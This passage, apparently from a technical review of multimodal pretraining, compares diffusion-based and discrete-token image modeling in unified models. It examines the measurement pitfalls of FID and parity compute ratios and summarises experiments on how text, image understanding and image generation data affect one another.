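Zhou and colleagues report two FID values for the same 7-billion-parameter linear model: 16.8 with 30,000 images and a guidance strength of 5, and 18.6 with 5,000 images and a strength of 3. Because both settings changed, we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference. If 3 is the better strength for Transfusion, the smaller sample must have raised FID by more than 1.8 points. The 1.8-point gap is larger than the gap between the 0.76-billion and 7-billion linear models in the earlier table, so a reader who mixed the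 two protocols could mistake the effect of sample size for that of a tenfold change in model size.

The choice of feature network affects FID even more. On CC12M, Bethune and colleagues' largest model has an FID of 10.1 with the usual network and 107.6 with DINOv2, another image model. Scores are comparable only if they use the same feature network, reference images and sample size.

Results also vary with the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Zhou and colleagues report one value for each model, so a small gap, such as 16.7 against 16.8 in FID, is not evidence that either design is better.

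### Why several sizes beat a single pair

Training one model from each family with the same number of parameters and amount of training data measures the gap between the families only at that point, and the gap may differ elsewhere. The U-Net layers halved Transfusion's FID at 0.16 billion parameters but cut it by only 14 per cent at 7 billion, so a comparison of the smallest pair alone would have greatly overstated their benefit at the larger size.

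A single pair may also sit at a good point for one family and a bad point for the other. Bethune and colleagues trained 262 masked diffusion models at 24 compute budgets between 5 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOPs. The additive Chinchilla formula did not fit their losses well, so they used an older form with a floor added:

L = E + (A/N^(a/b) + B/D)^b, with a ≈ 0.14 and b ≈ 0.17

The best model size grows as C^0.55 and the best token count as C^0.45, where C is training compute. At 3 billion parameters, a masked diffusion model is estimated to need at least 480 billion tokens, against 60 billion for an autoregressive model under the Chinchilla rule. Training both models at that size on 60 billion tokens would match their parameters, data and compute, but leave the diffusion model badly undertrained. The 480 billion figure is uncertain, since the published formula, 7,754 × N^0.84 for N parameters, gives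 about 700 billion at this size. An exponent of 0.82 would give about 460 billion.

Training models at several sizes also lets a difference in score be expressed as a difference in compute. A perplexity difference of 0.7 is hard to interpret by itself, but a scaling curve shows how much compute would close it. The parity FLOP ratio is the fraction of a baseline's compute that another model needs to reach the baseline's score. On logarithmic axes, the horizontal distance between the two curves gives this ratio.

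The compute ratio estimated from two scaling curves is sensitive to their slope. Between 0.16 and 7 billion parameters, the C4 perplexity of Transfusion's linear models falls from 14.8 to 7.7 while compute grows 44-fold, so a 10 per cent lower perplexity requires about 1.8 times the compute. FID falls only from 21.5 to 18.6 between 0.37 and 7 billion parameters, so a 10 per cent improvement requires more than eight times the compute. On a curve this flat, a small error in FID from guidance or sample size causes a large error in the estimated compute ratio. Compute ratios based on text perplexity are therefore more reliable than those based on FID.

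| What to match | Usual method | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Same layers and width | U-Net layers can double a small model; embedding tables and frozen encoders may go uncounted |
| Split or expert layers | Same active parameters | Total parameters can be 1.5 to more than 30 times the active ones |
| Image data | Same number of image tokens | 256 patches per image give four times as many images as 1,024 codes |
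| Repetition | Same total tokens | Diffusion adds new noise on each pass; discrete codes repeat exactly |
| Data mix | Same ratio of text to images | A ratio of sequences is not a ratio of tokens; caption order changes the task |
| Training compute | Same 6ND | Omits attention, encoders and the cost of generating images |
| Compute in a shared model | Same total compute | The unified model sees less text than the text-only model |
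| Training settings | Same learning rate and loss weight | The best values differ by family, encoder and size |
| Guidance | One fixed strength | Favours the model whose best strength is closest |
| FID | Same prompts | Changes with the number of images and the feature network |

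## Head-to-head runs of diffusion against discrete image tokens

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues trained Transfusion and a rebuilt version of Chameleon side by side at five sizes. Transfusion scored better on every benchmark, including the text-only ones. Later comparisons of diffusion with discrete image tokens were modeled on this experiment, and researchers in 2026 still call the two designs "Transfusion-style" and "Chameleon-style".

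### The 2024 Transfusion–Chameleon experiment

The five model sizes ranged from 0.16 to 7 billion parameters, and every model trained on 0.5 trillion tokens, half from text and half from captioned images. Training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) therefore ranged from 4.8 × 10²⁰ to 2.1 × 10²² FLOPs.

The two image autoencoders were matched apart from the quantisation step and shared most of their training loss. The shared part combined pixel errors, perceptual differences and a penalty for images that a second network could tell from real ones. Transfusion's autoencoder also had a very weak loss term that pulled its vectors towards a normal distribution, while Chameleon's had one that kept the encoder's outputs close to the codebook entries.

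For each benchmark, Zhou and colleagues fitted one straight line per model family on logarithmic axes and used the lines to estimate the parity FLOP ratio, with Chameleon's 7-billion-parameter model as the target. The smaller Chameleon models generated and captioned images so badly that they fell far from the larger models' trend, so Zhou and colleagues dropped points with an FID above 100, a CLIP score below 17 or a CIDEr score below 4.

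| Benchmark | Transfusion 7B | Chameleon 7B | Parity FLOP ratio | Slope implied by the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 perplexity (lower is better) | 7.72 | 8.41 | 0.489 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia perplexity (lower is better) | 4.28 | 4.69 | 0.526 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy on Llama 2's question sets, % | 61.5 | 59.1 | 0.600 | 0.08 |
| CIDEr, captioning | 27.2 | 18.0 | 0.218 | 0.27 |
| FID, image generation (lower is better) | 16.8 | 29.6 | 0.029 | 0.16 |
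| CLIP score, image generation | 25.5 | 24.3 | 0.319 | 0.04 |

Transfusion reaches Chameleon's FID with 34 times less compute (a ratio of 0.029). On text, it needs between half and three fifths of Chameleon's compute.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that Transfusion "scales significantly better", but they also describe the fitted lines as close to parallel. Parallel lines on logarithmic axes mean that Transfusion saves a constant factor of compute at every size, so the experiment gives little reason to expect its advantage to widen in larger models. For images, the lines are close to parallel partly because the fit leaves out the failed small models. Including them would make Chameleon's lines steeper, and the two families would converge as compute grows.

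### How an 8 per cent gap becomes a twofold compute gap

Transfusion's C4 perplexity is 8 per cent lower than Chameleon's, yet the parity ratio implies a twofold difference in compute. The slope of the scaling curve explains the conversion. Suppose that perplexity P falls with compute C as a power law with slope s:

P(C) = P(C₀) · (C/C₀)^−s

Here C₀ is the compute that both 7-billion-parameter models used. Setting Transfusion's perplexity equal to Chameleon's and solving for compute gives

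parity ratio = C/C₀ = (P_Transfusion / P_Chameleon)^(1/s)

With s = 0.12, the exponent 1/s is 8.3, and 0.918^8.3 is 0.49. On a flatter curve, the same difference in score corresponds to a larger difference in compute. The last column of the table above gives s, calculated from this formula.

The formula also amplifies measurement errors. A 1 per cent error in one model's C4 perplexity would change the ratio by 9 per cent. A 1 per cent error in its CLIP score, where the slope is only 0.04, would change the ratio by about 25 per cent.

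Errors in the slope also change the ratios. With a slope of 0.10 instead of 0.12, the C4 ratio would be 0.42, and with 0.15 it would be 0.57. The FID ratio is far more sensitive to the slope because the gap in FID is so large. Slopes of 0.12 and 0.20 would give savings of about 110-fold and 17-fold, instead of the published 34-fold.

A straight line assumes a constant slope, but on text the slope of C4 perplexity falls from 0.25 to 0.20, 0.15 and finally 0.13 between successive Transfusion sizes. A loss floor produces this kind of flattening. All five models were also trained on 0.5 trillion tokens, so they differ in compute only through their size, and the penalty for limited data stays fixed and acts as a second floor. A single line through all five models has a slope of 0.17, which would make the C4 ratio 0.60.

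The ratios can also be estimated by interpolating between model sizes, without the fitted line. Chameleon's perplexity of 8.41 lies between those of Transfusion's 1.4-billion and 7-billion-parameter models. Interpolation suggests that Transfusion would match it at about 3.6 billion parameters, which gives a ratio of 0.51. The same method gives 0.16 for CIDEr, against the published 0.218. The text ratios are therefore accurate to within about a fifth, and the captioning ratio is roughly right.

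The FID ratio is less reliable. It implies that a Transfusion model with 0.2 billion parameters matches a Chameleon model with 7 billion. But 0.2 billion is close to the smallest size tested, where Transfusion's FID changes fastest, so only the ratio's order of magnitude is informative.

All the models were trained on the same amount of data, so a ratio of 0.5 means that Transfusion could match Chameleon with half the parameters. The ratio does not compare the two families at their compute-optimal settings, because the smallest models were trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and the largest on 71, whereas the rule of thumb for text is 20.

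### Why text also improved

Both families learn text by next-token prediction, so a gap on text-only benchmarks was unexpected. To find its source, Zhou and colleagues started with the training recipe of Llama 2, Meta's text-only model, and made the changes one at a time in models with 0.76 billion parameters. Every version trained on 1 million text tokens per batch, and the versions that learned images also received 1 million image tokens or patches.

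| Model with 0.76 billion parameters | C4 perplexity | Wikipedia perplexity | Question accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 recipe, text only | 10.1 | 5.8 | 53.7 |
| Llama 2 recipe plus diffusion on images (Transfusion) | 10.4 | 6.0 | 51.7 |
| Llama 2 recipe plus Chameleon's stability changes, text only | 11.0 | 6.3 | 51.9 |
| The same plus discrete image tokens (Chameleon) | 11.8 | 6.8 | 48.9 |

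Both methods raise perplexity on C4 text compared with text-only training. Diffusion raises it by 3 per cent. Chameleon's stability changes raise it by 9 per cent without any image training, and the image tokens add another 7 per cent.

The stability changes therefore account for about two thirds of the loss gap between the two models, and the difference in how they learn images accounts for the rest. The split is nearly the same for Wikipedia perplexity and question accuracy. If it also holds at 7 billion parameters, the method of learning images alone would give a C4 parity ratio of about 0.8 instead of 0.489, and most of the twofold saving on text would come from Chameleon's changes to the Llama recipe.

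These changes add normalisation inside and after the attention layers, a penalty that keeps the model's output scores from drifting, and a lower learning rate. Zhou and colleagues tried removing them in preliminary experiments, but training became unstable. This instability is a drawback of the Chameleon recipe, though a more stable way of training on discrete tokens might avoid it.

Zhou and colleagues offer two untested hypotheses for the part due to image tokens. One is that text and image tokens compete in the output distribution. Chameleon chooses each next token from a single vocabulary of words and image codes, so any probability it gives to image codes in the middle of a sentence is wasted. The other is that diffusion needs fewer parameters to generate images, leaving more of the network's capacity for text.

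The size of the loss increase counts against the most direct form of the first hypothesis, that the model wastes probability on image tokens when predicting text. Training on image tokens raised the C4 loss by 0.07 nats. To lose that much through wasted probability, the model would have to put about 7 per cent of its probability on image tokens at a typical text position. That seems unlikely because text and images come in long separate blocks, so a model should easily learn which kind of token comes next. Competition between the two could still do harm less directly, for example by distorting the output layer during training.

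Later work makes the capacity explanation more plausible without confirming it. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from Meta, trained models with 1.5 billion active parameters per token on web text and very simple images. Text perplexity was 0.27 worse than in a text-only model when text and images shared all weights, but 0.21 better when they had separate feed-forward layers. The paper concludes that text and images compete mainly for the feed-forward layers.

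However, the default models in that study generate images by flow matching, so the result shows that a continuous method also competes with text, not that discrete tokens compete more. The study also trained a version on discrete codes from a newer tokenizer, UniTok, and its text still benefited from simple images. That version had separate feed-forward layers and a separate output head for image codes, which removes both suspected causes at once.

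Tong and colleagues, who also use separate feed-forward layers, found text perplexity close to that of a text-only model for every continuous image representation they tried. This agrees with the 2024 ablation, in which diffusion made text modeling only slightly worse, but Tong and colleagues trained no discrete baseline for comparison.

### How well the two models were matched

The two models had the same number of parameters, training tokens and theoretical FLOPs, but differed in several other ways that affect the scores.

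Chameleon's lower learning rate is one of the stability changes counted above. Both models also used Chameleon's guidance strength, which did not suit Transfusion. A better value would probably have widened Transfusion's lead in FID and CLIP score.

Transfusion was also trained on almost four times as many images as Chameleon, because it uses 256 tokens per image and Chameleon uses 1,024. The extra images do not explain the gap in image quality. When Zhou and colleagues trained the 0.76-billion-parameter Transfusion model with 1,024 patches per image, and therefore on the same number of images as Chameleon, its FID barely changed.

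In captioning, by contrast, the CIDEr score was 12.0 with 1,024 patches and 16.0 with 256. If the same proportion held at 7 billion parameters, Transfusion with 1,024 patches would score about 20 instead of 27.2, against Chameleon's 18.0, and the parity ratio would rise from 0.22 to about 0.6. Much of the captioning advantage may therefore come from fitting more captioned images into the same token budget, which is a practical benefit of merging patches, not of avoiding quantisation.

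Even identical autoencoders differ greatly in how much information they can pass on. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Image Generation with Masked Bit Modeling*, propose a common measure, the bit budget. For a grid of n positions, it is

discrete: n × log₂(codebook size)

continuous: n × 16 × (numbers per position)

The factor of 16 is the number of bits that store each number during training. The formula gives the following budgets for Transfusion's experiment and for two later comparisons, one in images alone and one in unified models:

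| Comparison | Discrete, bits per image | Continuous, bits per image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfusion and Chameleon, 2024 | 14,336 | 131,072 | 9 |
| Text-to-image models, 2025 | 3,328 | 65,536 | 20 |
| Unified models, 2026 | 8,064 | 4,718,592 | 585 |

These are upper limits, because a model may leave codes unused and continuous numbers are often redundant. In the 2026 comparison, the continuous representation takes about four times as many bits as the raw 224 × 224 picture it describes, so the formula is of little use for representations this wide. It does show that a comparison "matched except for quantisation" still leaves a large difference in capacity.

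### Whether the gap persists

In a 2026 comparison of unified models at matched budgets, discrete image tokens still trailed diffusion in image generation, while results on image understanding were mixed. Work on image generation alone has closed the gap with better discrete tokenizers and output layers.

In *Multimodal Flow*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a Transfusion-style model, a Chameleon-style model and their own design, which turns text as well as images into continuous vectors and generates both by flow matching. Each model had 1.6 billion trainable parameters and was trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens, then fine-tuned on 5 billion. They used the same data and optimisation settings for all three, and matched the parameter counts to within 0.002 per cent by adjusting the width of the feed-forward layers. The scores below cover prompt-following (GenEval) and four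 sets of questions about images, and higher is better on all of them.

| Benchmark | Transfusion-style | Chameleon-style | Multimodal Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.669 | 0.374 | 0.713 |
| GQA | 52.8 | 45.8 | 55.6 |
| VQAv2 | 68.5 | 56.4 | 69.0 |
| MMBench | 33.7 | 38.4 | 46.7 |
| SEED-Bench | 31.3 | 42.4 | 51.9 |

The Transfusion-style model generates images that fit the prompt far better, and it scores higher on two of the four question sets. The Chameleon-style model scores higher on the other two, including SEED-Bench, where it leads by 11 points. SEED-Bench questions have four possible answers, so the Transfusion-style model's 31.3 per cent is little better than guessing. This low score may come from how the model learned to answer such questions during the short fine-tuning.

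The comparison is valuable partly because Tao and colleagues were promoting a third design and had little reason to favour either of the older two. But the image representations are much less closely matched than the parameter counts. The continuous models use vectors from the pretrained encoder SigLIP 2, while the discrete model uses 576 codes per image from a tokenizer called VQ-16.

The test therefore does not separate the effect of quantisation from that of a stronger pretrained encoder. It also covers only one model size and reports no text-only scores for the three designs, so it cannot be used to estimate a scaling slope or parity ratio, or to tell whether discrete tokens harm text performance.

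The third design's lead in every row suggests that there are more options than those represented by Transfusion and Chameleon. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) treats the best way to combine discrete and continuous data as an open problem. Its options include turning everything into tokens in a shared space and coupling discrete and continuous diffusion in one model.

Transfusion replaced Chameleon's discrete image codes with continuous vectors, and it also let all patches of an image use information from one another, where Chameleon generates codes in a fixed order. *Fluid* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the two changes separately by training text-to-image models with 150 million to 3 billion parameters in four versions, combining discrete or continuous tokens with a fixed or random order of generation. The random-order models used attention in both directions.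 In the continuous versions, a small diffusion network generates each vector, while the main transformer still works token by token.

The comparison was better matched than in 2024 in several ways. Every model used 256 tokens per image, so the same number of image tokens always represented the same number of images. Fan and colleagues tuned guidance for each evaluation score and gave discrete and continuous models different learning-rate schedules, because discrete models trained better with a falling rate. But the two pretrained tokenizers were unequal, since the continuous one reconstructed images with about a third of the squared error of the discrete one.

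Continuous tokens mainly improved FID and visual quality. Generation order mainly affected GenEval, where random-order models did better, especially on prompts with several objects. The version closest to Chameleon, which used discrete tokens in a fixed order, stopped improving on both scores at about 1 billion parameters. The version with continuous tokens in random order kept improving up to 3 billion.

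This helps explain Transfusion's lead, which probably comes from both changes. It also fits the 2024 mask ablation, in which continuous vectors alone were not enough to make a good image generator. Purely causal attention tripled the FID of a Transfusion model with linear layers.

Validation loss followed a power law in model size for all four versions, including the one whose scores had stopped improving. A discrete model can thus keep getting better at predicting codes without producing better pictures, and extrapolating from its loss would miss the plateau in its scores.

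Yu and colleagues at Amazon challenge the idea that discrete tokens are inherently worse. They trained discrete tokenizers with 256 tokens per image and 10 to 256 bits per token. At 64 bits per token, or 16,384 bits per image, the reconstructed images had an FID of 0.50, better than the 0.62 of SD-VAE, a widely used continuous autoencoder. The 2024 Chameleon baseline used only slightly fewer bits per image (14,336), so the larger bit budget can't fully explain the difference between the two discrete tokenizers. The newer one also starts from SigLIP 2 and has a more modern training recipe.

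Better reconstruction did not automatically give better generation. An ordinary output layer needs one score for every code, and the number of codes doubles with each extra bit. The researchers therefore built a head that generates the bits of a code in a few steps, starting with all of them hidden. They compared the two with models of the same base size on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs:

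| Bits per token | Reconstruction FID | Generation FID, ordinary output layer | Generation FID, bit-by-bit head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| 14 | 1.06 | 1.52 | 1.22 |
| 16 | 1.02 | 1.63 | 1.19 |
| 18 | 0.93 | 1.91 | 1.20 |
| 32 | 0.70 | out of memory | 1.37 |
| 64 | 0.50 | out of memory | 1.67 |

Reconstruction improves with every added bit per code, but generation is best at 14 bits with the ordinary output layer and 16 with the new head. Beyond those sizes, the difficulty of predicting the codes grows faster than the information they carry. The 2024 baseline's 14 bits were a sensible choice for its ordinary output layer, and a larger codebook alone would probably not have improved its generation.

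The final model of this type, with 415 million parameters, reached a generation FID of 1.13, matching the best continuous model in the comparison, which has 839 million. A larger version reached 0.99. These results show that discrete tokens can match continuous ones in image quality. However, the models generate images from a class label and write no text, and the continuous models' scores come from their own publications, with different model sizes and training lengths. Yu and colleagues also note that filling in bits step by step resembles the repeated denoising of diffusion, so part of the recovery comes from adopting diffusion's main advantage.

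It is uncertain whether these gains would carry over to unified models. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) trained models to predict text and discrete image tokens together, starting from the language model Qwen3. A tokenizer that reconstructed images accurately did not necessarily produce tokens that the model could learn well alongside text. A fair rerun of the 2024 experiment would therefore have to choose its discrete tokenizer mainly by how well the joint model trains, and secondarily by reconstruction quality.

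Discrete tokens also have a practical advantage that parity FLOP ratios omit. A developer can convert every image to codes before training and store the codes compactly. *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) reports that this raised training throughput by about 30 per cent over continuous tokens, at sequences of about 8,000 tokens. That gain would cancel a parity ratio of 0.8, the estimate above for the compute that diffusion alone saves on text. It would offset little of the advantage in image generation that Zhou and colleagues measured.

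## Experiments that add one kind of data to a fixed amount of another

The head-to-head runs compare one unified model with another, so they cannot measure how much text quality a model loses by learning images at all. To measure that loss, researchers train one model on a fixed amount of text and another on the same text plus images, then compare the two on held-out text. The Transfusion ablation, in which diffusion training raised C4 perplexity by 3 per cent, was a small experiment of this kind. Researchers can also fix the amount of image data and increase the amount of text.

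### Equal text tokens or equal compute

When a multimodal model and a text-only model have trained on the same number of text tokens, any gap in their text perplexity is the effect of learning images in the same network, although the multimodal model has used more compute. If they are instead compared at equal total compute, the gap also reflects the extra text that the text-only model trained on.

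The relevant comparison depends on whether the developer is limited by text or by compute. Tong and colleagues argue that high-quality text is close to running out. A developer who has already used all of it cannot improve the model with more text, and needs to know only whether adding images makes the model worse. A developer with text to spare gives up some text training for every image token, so the relevant comparison is between models trained with equal compute.

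In the Chinchilla formula, doubling the training text of a text-only model with 1.5 billion parameters from 520 billion to 1.04 trillion tokens lowers the part of the loss due to limited training data from 0.215 to 0.177. This makes perplexity about 4 per cent lower. A multimodal model of the same size trained on 520 billion text tokens and 520 billion image tokens could therefore match a text-only model trained on the same amount of text, but have about 4 per cent higher perplexity than one trained with the same compute.

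Total compute is harder to define when a model depends on a pretrained image encoder. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) propose counting lifetime compute, which is the compute used in all the training stages that produced the model. They study models that take images as input but generate only text, and compare their text scores with those of a text-only model at the same lifetime compute.

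Counting the compute used to train the image encoder can more than triple the budget of the matching text-only model. According to Brown and colleagues' figures, SigLIP 2, the default encoder of Tong and colleagues, was trained on 40 billion image-text samples, or about 10 trillion image tokens. It has roughly 400 million parameters, so the 6ND formula gives about 2.4 × 10²² FLOPs for its training. A unified model with 1.5 billion active parameters uses about 9 × 10²¹ FLOPs on a trillion tokens.

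### Text with video and text with captioned images

For the equal-text baseline, Tong and colleagues trained a text-only model on 520 billion tokens from DCLM, a corpus of web text. They trained several unified models on the same amount of text plus 520 billion multimodal tokens.

Adding raw video, sampled at one frame per second with no accompanying text, gave the lowest perplexity of all the mixtures on held-out DCLM text, slightly lower than the text-only model's. Adding captioned web images from the MetaCLIP collection gave the highest perplexity. Adding a mixture of video, captioned images and action-labelled video gave slightly higher perplexity than text alone.

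At 256 tokens per frame, 520 billion tokens is about two billion frames. A network that learns to predict that much video without getting worse at text cannot be badly short of capacity. These models' separate feed-forward layers probably help.

Relative to the text-only model, every mixture did worse on Notes, an in-house corpus that differs more from the training text, than on DCLM. The ranking of the mixtures stayed the same. Tong and colleagues describe the drop as a possible minor trade-off in text generalisation. The gain from video on DCLM is therefore weak evidence that video improves language models in general.

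### Whether captions cause the damage

A unified model learns to predict captions with the same next-token loss as web documents. If a caption takes about 30 tokens, as in Transfusion's data, 520 billion tokens of captioned images contain about 55 billion caption tokens. Short image descriptions then make up almost a tenth of the text that the model learns to predict. Tong and colleagues suspect that this shift in the text distribution, rather than the images, raises perplexity.

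To measure the shift, they drew 100,000 samples from each caption source and from DCLM and cut each sample to 2,000 characters. An embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, turned every sample into a vector. They then computed the cosine distance between the average vector u of the captions and the average vector v of DCLM:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

| Caption source | Distance from DCLM |
|---|---|
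| MetaCLIP, original web captions | 0.196 |
| Shutterstock, stock photographs | 0.215 |
| MetaCLIP, captions rewritten by a vision-language model | 0.286 |

The rewritten and Shutterstock captions are further from DCLM than the original ones, and they worsened text perplexity more, especially on Notes. The two MetaCLIP rows are the most informative pair because they have the same images but different captions. Three sources are too few to establish a correlation, and a distance between averages ignores variation within each source. A direct test would add the captions without their images, but Tong and colleagues report no such run.

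*Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) supports the idea with a different kind of data. It continues training language models on images, using either captions or interleaved documents, in which text and pictures alternate. Interleaved documents resemble ordinary web pages and shift the text distribution only mildly, while captions shift it strongly. Tong and colleagues did not include interleaved documents in their study, so it is not yet known whether training a unified model on them would avoid harming its text performance.

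Other results suggest that images also do some harm of their own. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, researchers paired 50 billion text tokens with 50 billion tokens of visual data, most of it without captions, and compared text perplexity with a model trained on the text alone. As the visual data became more complex, the effect changed sign:

| Visual data added to 50 billion text tokens | Change in text perplexity |
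|---|---|
| Images of a single solid colour | −0.211 |
| Images of random noise | −0.183 |
| Video clips | +0.052 |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 |

Most of the photographs had no captions, so captions cannot have done much damage, and the researchers attribute the rise in text perplexity to competition for the network's parameters. The rise is small, less than half a per cent of the perplexities of 16 to 19 in the study's longer runs. To check the baseline, they also trained a model on both kinds of data with the visual loss weighted at zero, and its results were very close to those of the text-only model. The improvement from solid colours therefore comes from learning to predict them, not from their presence in the batch. Solid colours contain almost no information about language, so the benefit is more likely an effect on how training proceeds than a transfer of knowledge.

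The video result conflicts with that of Tong and colleagues, who found that adding video data slightly improved text performance on DCLM. The two studies used different clips and very different training lengths, and both effects are small. Video probably has little effect on text performance in models of this design.

Training on discrete image tokens can also harm a model's text predictions. In *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models*, the choice of image tokenizer changed the model's loss on text. When the researchers put every image before its caption, so that the models learned to describe images but not to generate them, the gap in text loss between tokenizers largely disappeared. The models still trained on captions, so the gap must have come mainly from predicting image tokens. The experiment compares tokenizers with each other, not with a text-only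 model, so it does not measure the total effect of image data on text loss.

When a model represents images as continuous vectors and has separate feed-forward layers, captions probably cause most of the harm to text performance, and learning images probably adds a little more. With discrete tokens, the image half of the training can matter as well.

Sources of captioned images have different strengths, so a developer cannot choose among them only by how closely their captions resemble web text. Rewritten captions improved answers to questions about images, and Shutterstock's pictures improved image generation. Tong and colleagues got most of both benefits by training on MetaCLIP data to describe images and Shutterstock data to generate them.

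### How text, image understanding and image generation affect one another

Adding text data helps a model with images more reliably than adding image data helps it with text. Tong and colleagues trained models on every combination of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 billion text tokens with the same amounts of Shutterstock data. For every amount of image data, adding text lowered the diffusion loss and raised GenEval scores. Adding images to a fixed amount of text hardly changed perplexity, which improved slightly on DCLM and worsened slightly on Notes.

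*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* splits image data into image understanding (predicting a caption from an image) and image generation (producing an image from a caption). It holds one kind of data at 50 billion tokens and adds 12.5, 33, 75 or 200 billion tokens of another, so the added kind makes up 20 to 80 per cent of the total.

| Added data | Effect on text | Effect on understanding | Effect on generation |
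|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | Better with every increase | Better with every increase |
| Image understanding | Slightly worse | – | Clearly better |
| Image generation | Roughly unchanged | Roughly unchanged | – |

To measure how each image task affects the other, the researchers started from a model already trained on 50 billion text tokens, because a model without any language can hardly caption an image. They attribute the slight harm from understanding data to its captions, which agrees with Tong and colleagues' explanation. The pattern also held for three other image representations, including raw pixels and UniTok's discrete codes.

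Tong and colleagues suggest that text helps image generation because benchmarks such as GenEval test whether an image follows a written prompt. That can only be part of the explanation, because in the other study adding text also lowered the diffusion loss on images generated without a prompt. Text training must therefore improve something in the shared network that is useful for images in general.

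Adding data increases the training compute as well as changing the mixture. The model with 200 billion added text tokens used five times the compute of the 50-billion-token baseline. It generated better images, so the added text helped, but the experiment doesn't show whether using the same compute to train on more images would have helped more.

Tong and colleagues ran the stricter comparison for visual question answering. They trained models on 20 billion tokens of questions about images plus 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or plain text. They trained one baseline on the 20 billion tokens alone and another on 100 billion tokens of questions. All three mixtures beat both baselines. Sets of questions are small compared with the web, so the 100-billion-token baseline may have been trained on the same examples many times, which would exaggerate the advantage of the mixtures.

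The same held for robot navigation, where the model reads four video frames and an action written as text, then predicts the next view. Replacing half of 100 billion navigation tokens with general data improved the results, and raw video helped most. In further runs with 200 billion tokens each, performance stopped improving once navigation data reached about 1 per cent of the total.

### Removing single concepts from synthetic scenes

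Web data mixes too many things to show exactly what a model transfers from one task to another. For a cleaner test, the researchers behind the 50-billion-token experiments rendered about a million scenes of simple 3D objects, extending a synthetic data set called CLEVR. A program placed the objects, so the researchers knew the colour, shape, size, position and number of objects in every scene. For example, they could delete every example with a yellow object from the generation data but keep yellow objects in the captions and questions. If a model could then draw a yellow object on request, it must have learned the concept from the captions and questions.

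Each test had a baseline, which saw the concept in both tasks, and a control, which saw it in neither. The results depended on the concept:

- Colours and shapes did not transfer in either direction. Accuracy fell to about the level of the control.
- Positions, sizes and numbers of objects transferred partly from understanding to generation.
- In the opposite direction only counting transferred, and only slightly.

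Even when transfer failed, training on a concept in one task sometimes helped models learn it later in the other. The researchers trained the models for 2,000 more steps on data that included the missing concept and measured accuracy every 200 steps. Models that had previously drawn a colour or shape learned to answer questions about it faster than the control, and their mean accuracy over these steps was 0.13 to 0.27 higher. Models that had previously answered questions about a concept had no such advantage in learning to draw colours and only a small one for shapes.

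This may explain why training on image generation seemed neither to help nor to hurt in the experiments with real data. Such training may build detailed visual features that common question sets do not test and that a model uses only after further training.

With 100 prompts or questions per concept, an accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 5 points, so small differences could be due to chance. The researchers used the same vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to caption the scenes and to judge the generated pictures, so its mistakes could affect both.

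### Mixtures at a fixed number of tokens

If text and understanding help generation but generation gives little back, an even split wastes tokens. To find a better one, the same researchers trained models on 1 trillion tokens each and varied the mixture. Because the total stays constant, these runs have equal compute. Six of the mixtures show the pattern, with VQA standing for the average accuracy over sets of questions about images:

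| Text / understanding / generation, % | Text perplexity | Text accuracy, % | VQA, % | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 45 / 45 | 19.27 | 41.9 | 32.7 | 0.148 |
| 50 / 5 / 45 | 16.05 | 45.3 | 35.0 | 0.206 |
| 50 / 25 / 25 | 15.98 | 46.6 | 37.0 | 0.219 |
| 50 / 45 / 5 | 16.03 | 46.1 | 37.8 | 0.200 |
| 70 / 25 / 5 | 15.68 | 46.9 | 38.5 | 0.237 |
| 90 / 5 / 5 | 15.48 | 48.1 | 35.8 | 0.204 |

Text perplexity depends almost entirely on the share of text. At 50 per cent text, perplexity stays between 15.98 and 16.06 however the researchers divide the rest between understanding and generation.

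The Chinchilla formula helps separate the effect of having less text from the effect of the images. Between 500 and 900 billion text tokens, it predicts that a text-only model's perplexity should fall by about 3 per cent. The measured fall is also about 3 per cent, so in this range the images seem to do little harm beyond displacing text. Between 100 and 500 billion text tokens, the formula predicts a 12 per cent fall, but the measured fall is 17 per cent. At 100 billion, image data outnumbers text nine to one, and the excess may come from interference that is too small to see in more balanced mixtures. The formula's constants come from different data and models, so only the size of the contrast is informative.

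The researchers chose 70 per cent text, 25 per cent understanding and 5 per cent generation as the best mixture. The exact ratio is somewhat uncertain, because the generation scores vary erratically between neighbouring mixtures and every model used the same random seed. Brown and colleagues also chose 70 per cent text for their text-output models, after a sweep in which it gave the best visual understanding and only slightly worse text performance.

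A larger experiment supports the general direction of these results. The researchers trained mixture-of-experts models with 13.5 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them active, on 2 trillion tokens each. They also trained a dense model with 3.5 billion parameters on the balanced mixture. Another run, which introduced images late in training, did worse than the balanced run on text and on average VQA.

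| Measure | Expert model, 50 / 25 / 25 | Expert model, 70 / 25 / 5 | Dense model, 50 / 25 / 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text perplexity | 11.97 | 11.67 | 12.14 |
| Text accuracy, % | 52.9 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| VQA, % | 41.4 | 43.1 | 40.5 |
| GenEval | 0.467 | 0.482 | 0.459 |
| Diffusion loss | 0.261 | 0.272 | 0.266 |
| FID, 50,000 images | 5.13 | 5.23 | – |

The skewed mixture has 100 billion generation tokens instead of 500 billion, yet its images follow prompts slightly better. Its diffusion loss and FID are slightly worse, so text and understanding data help images match their prompts, while image quality still depends on how many images the model has learned to generate. Part of the improvement in text comes from the 400 billion extra text tokens. The dense model uses more than twice the compute per token but does worse on text, question answering and prompt-following, which supports the expert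 design.

Because the set includes no text-only run, its results can be used to rank mixtures but not to measure how much text quality a model of this size loses by also training on images.

### How much extra compute makes up for the images

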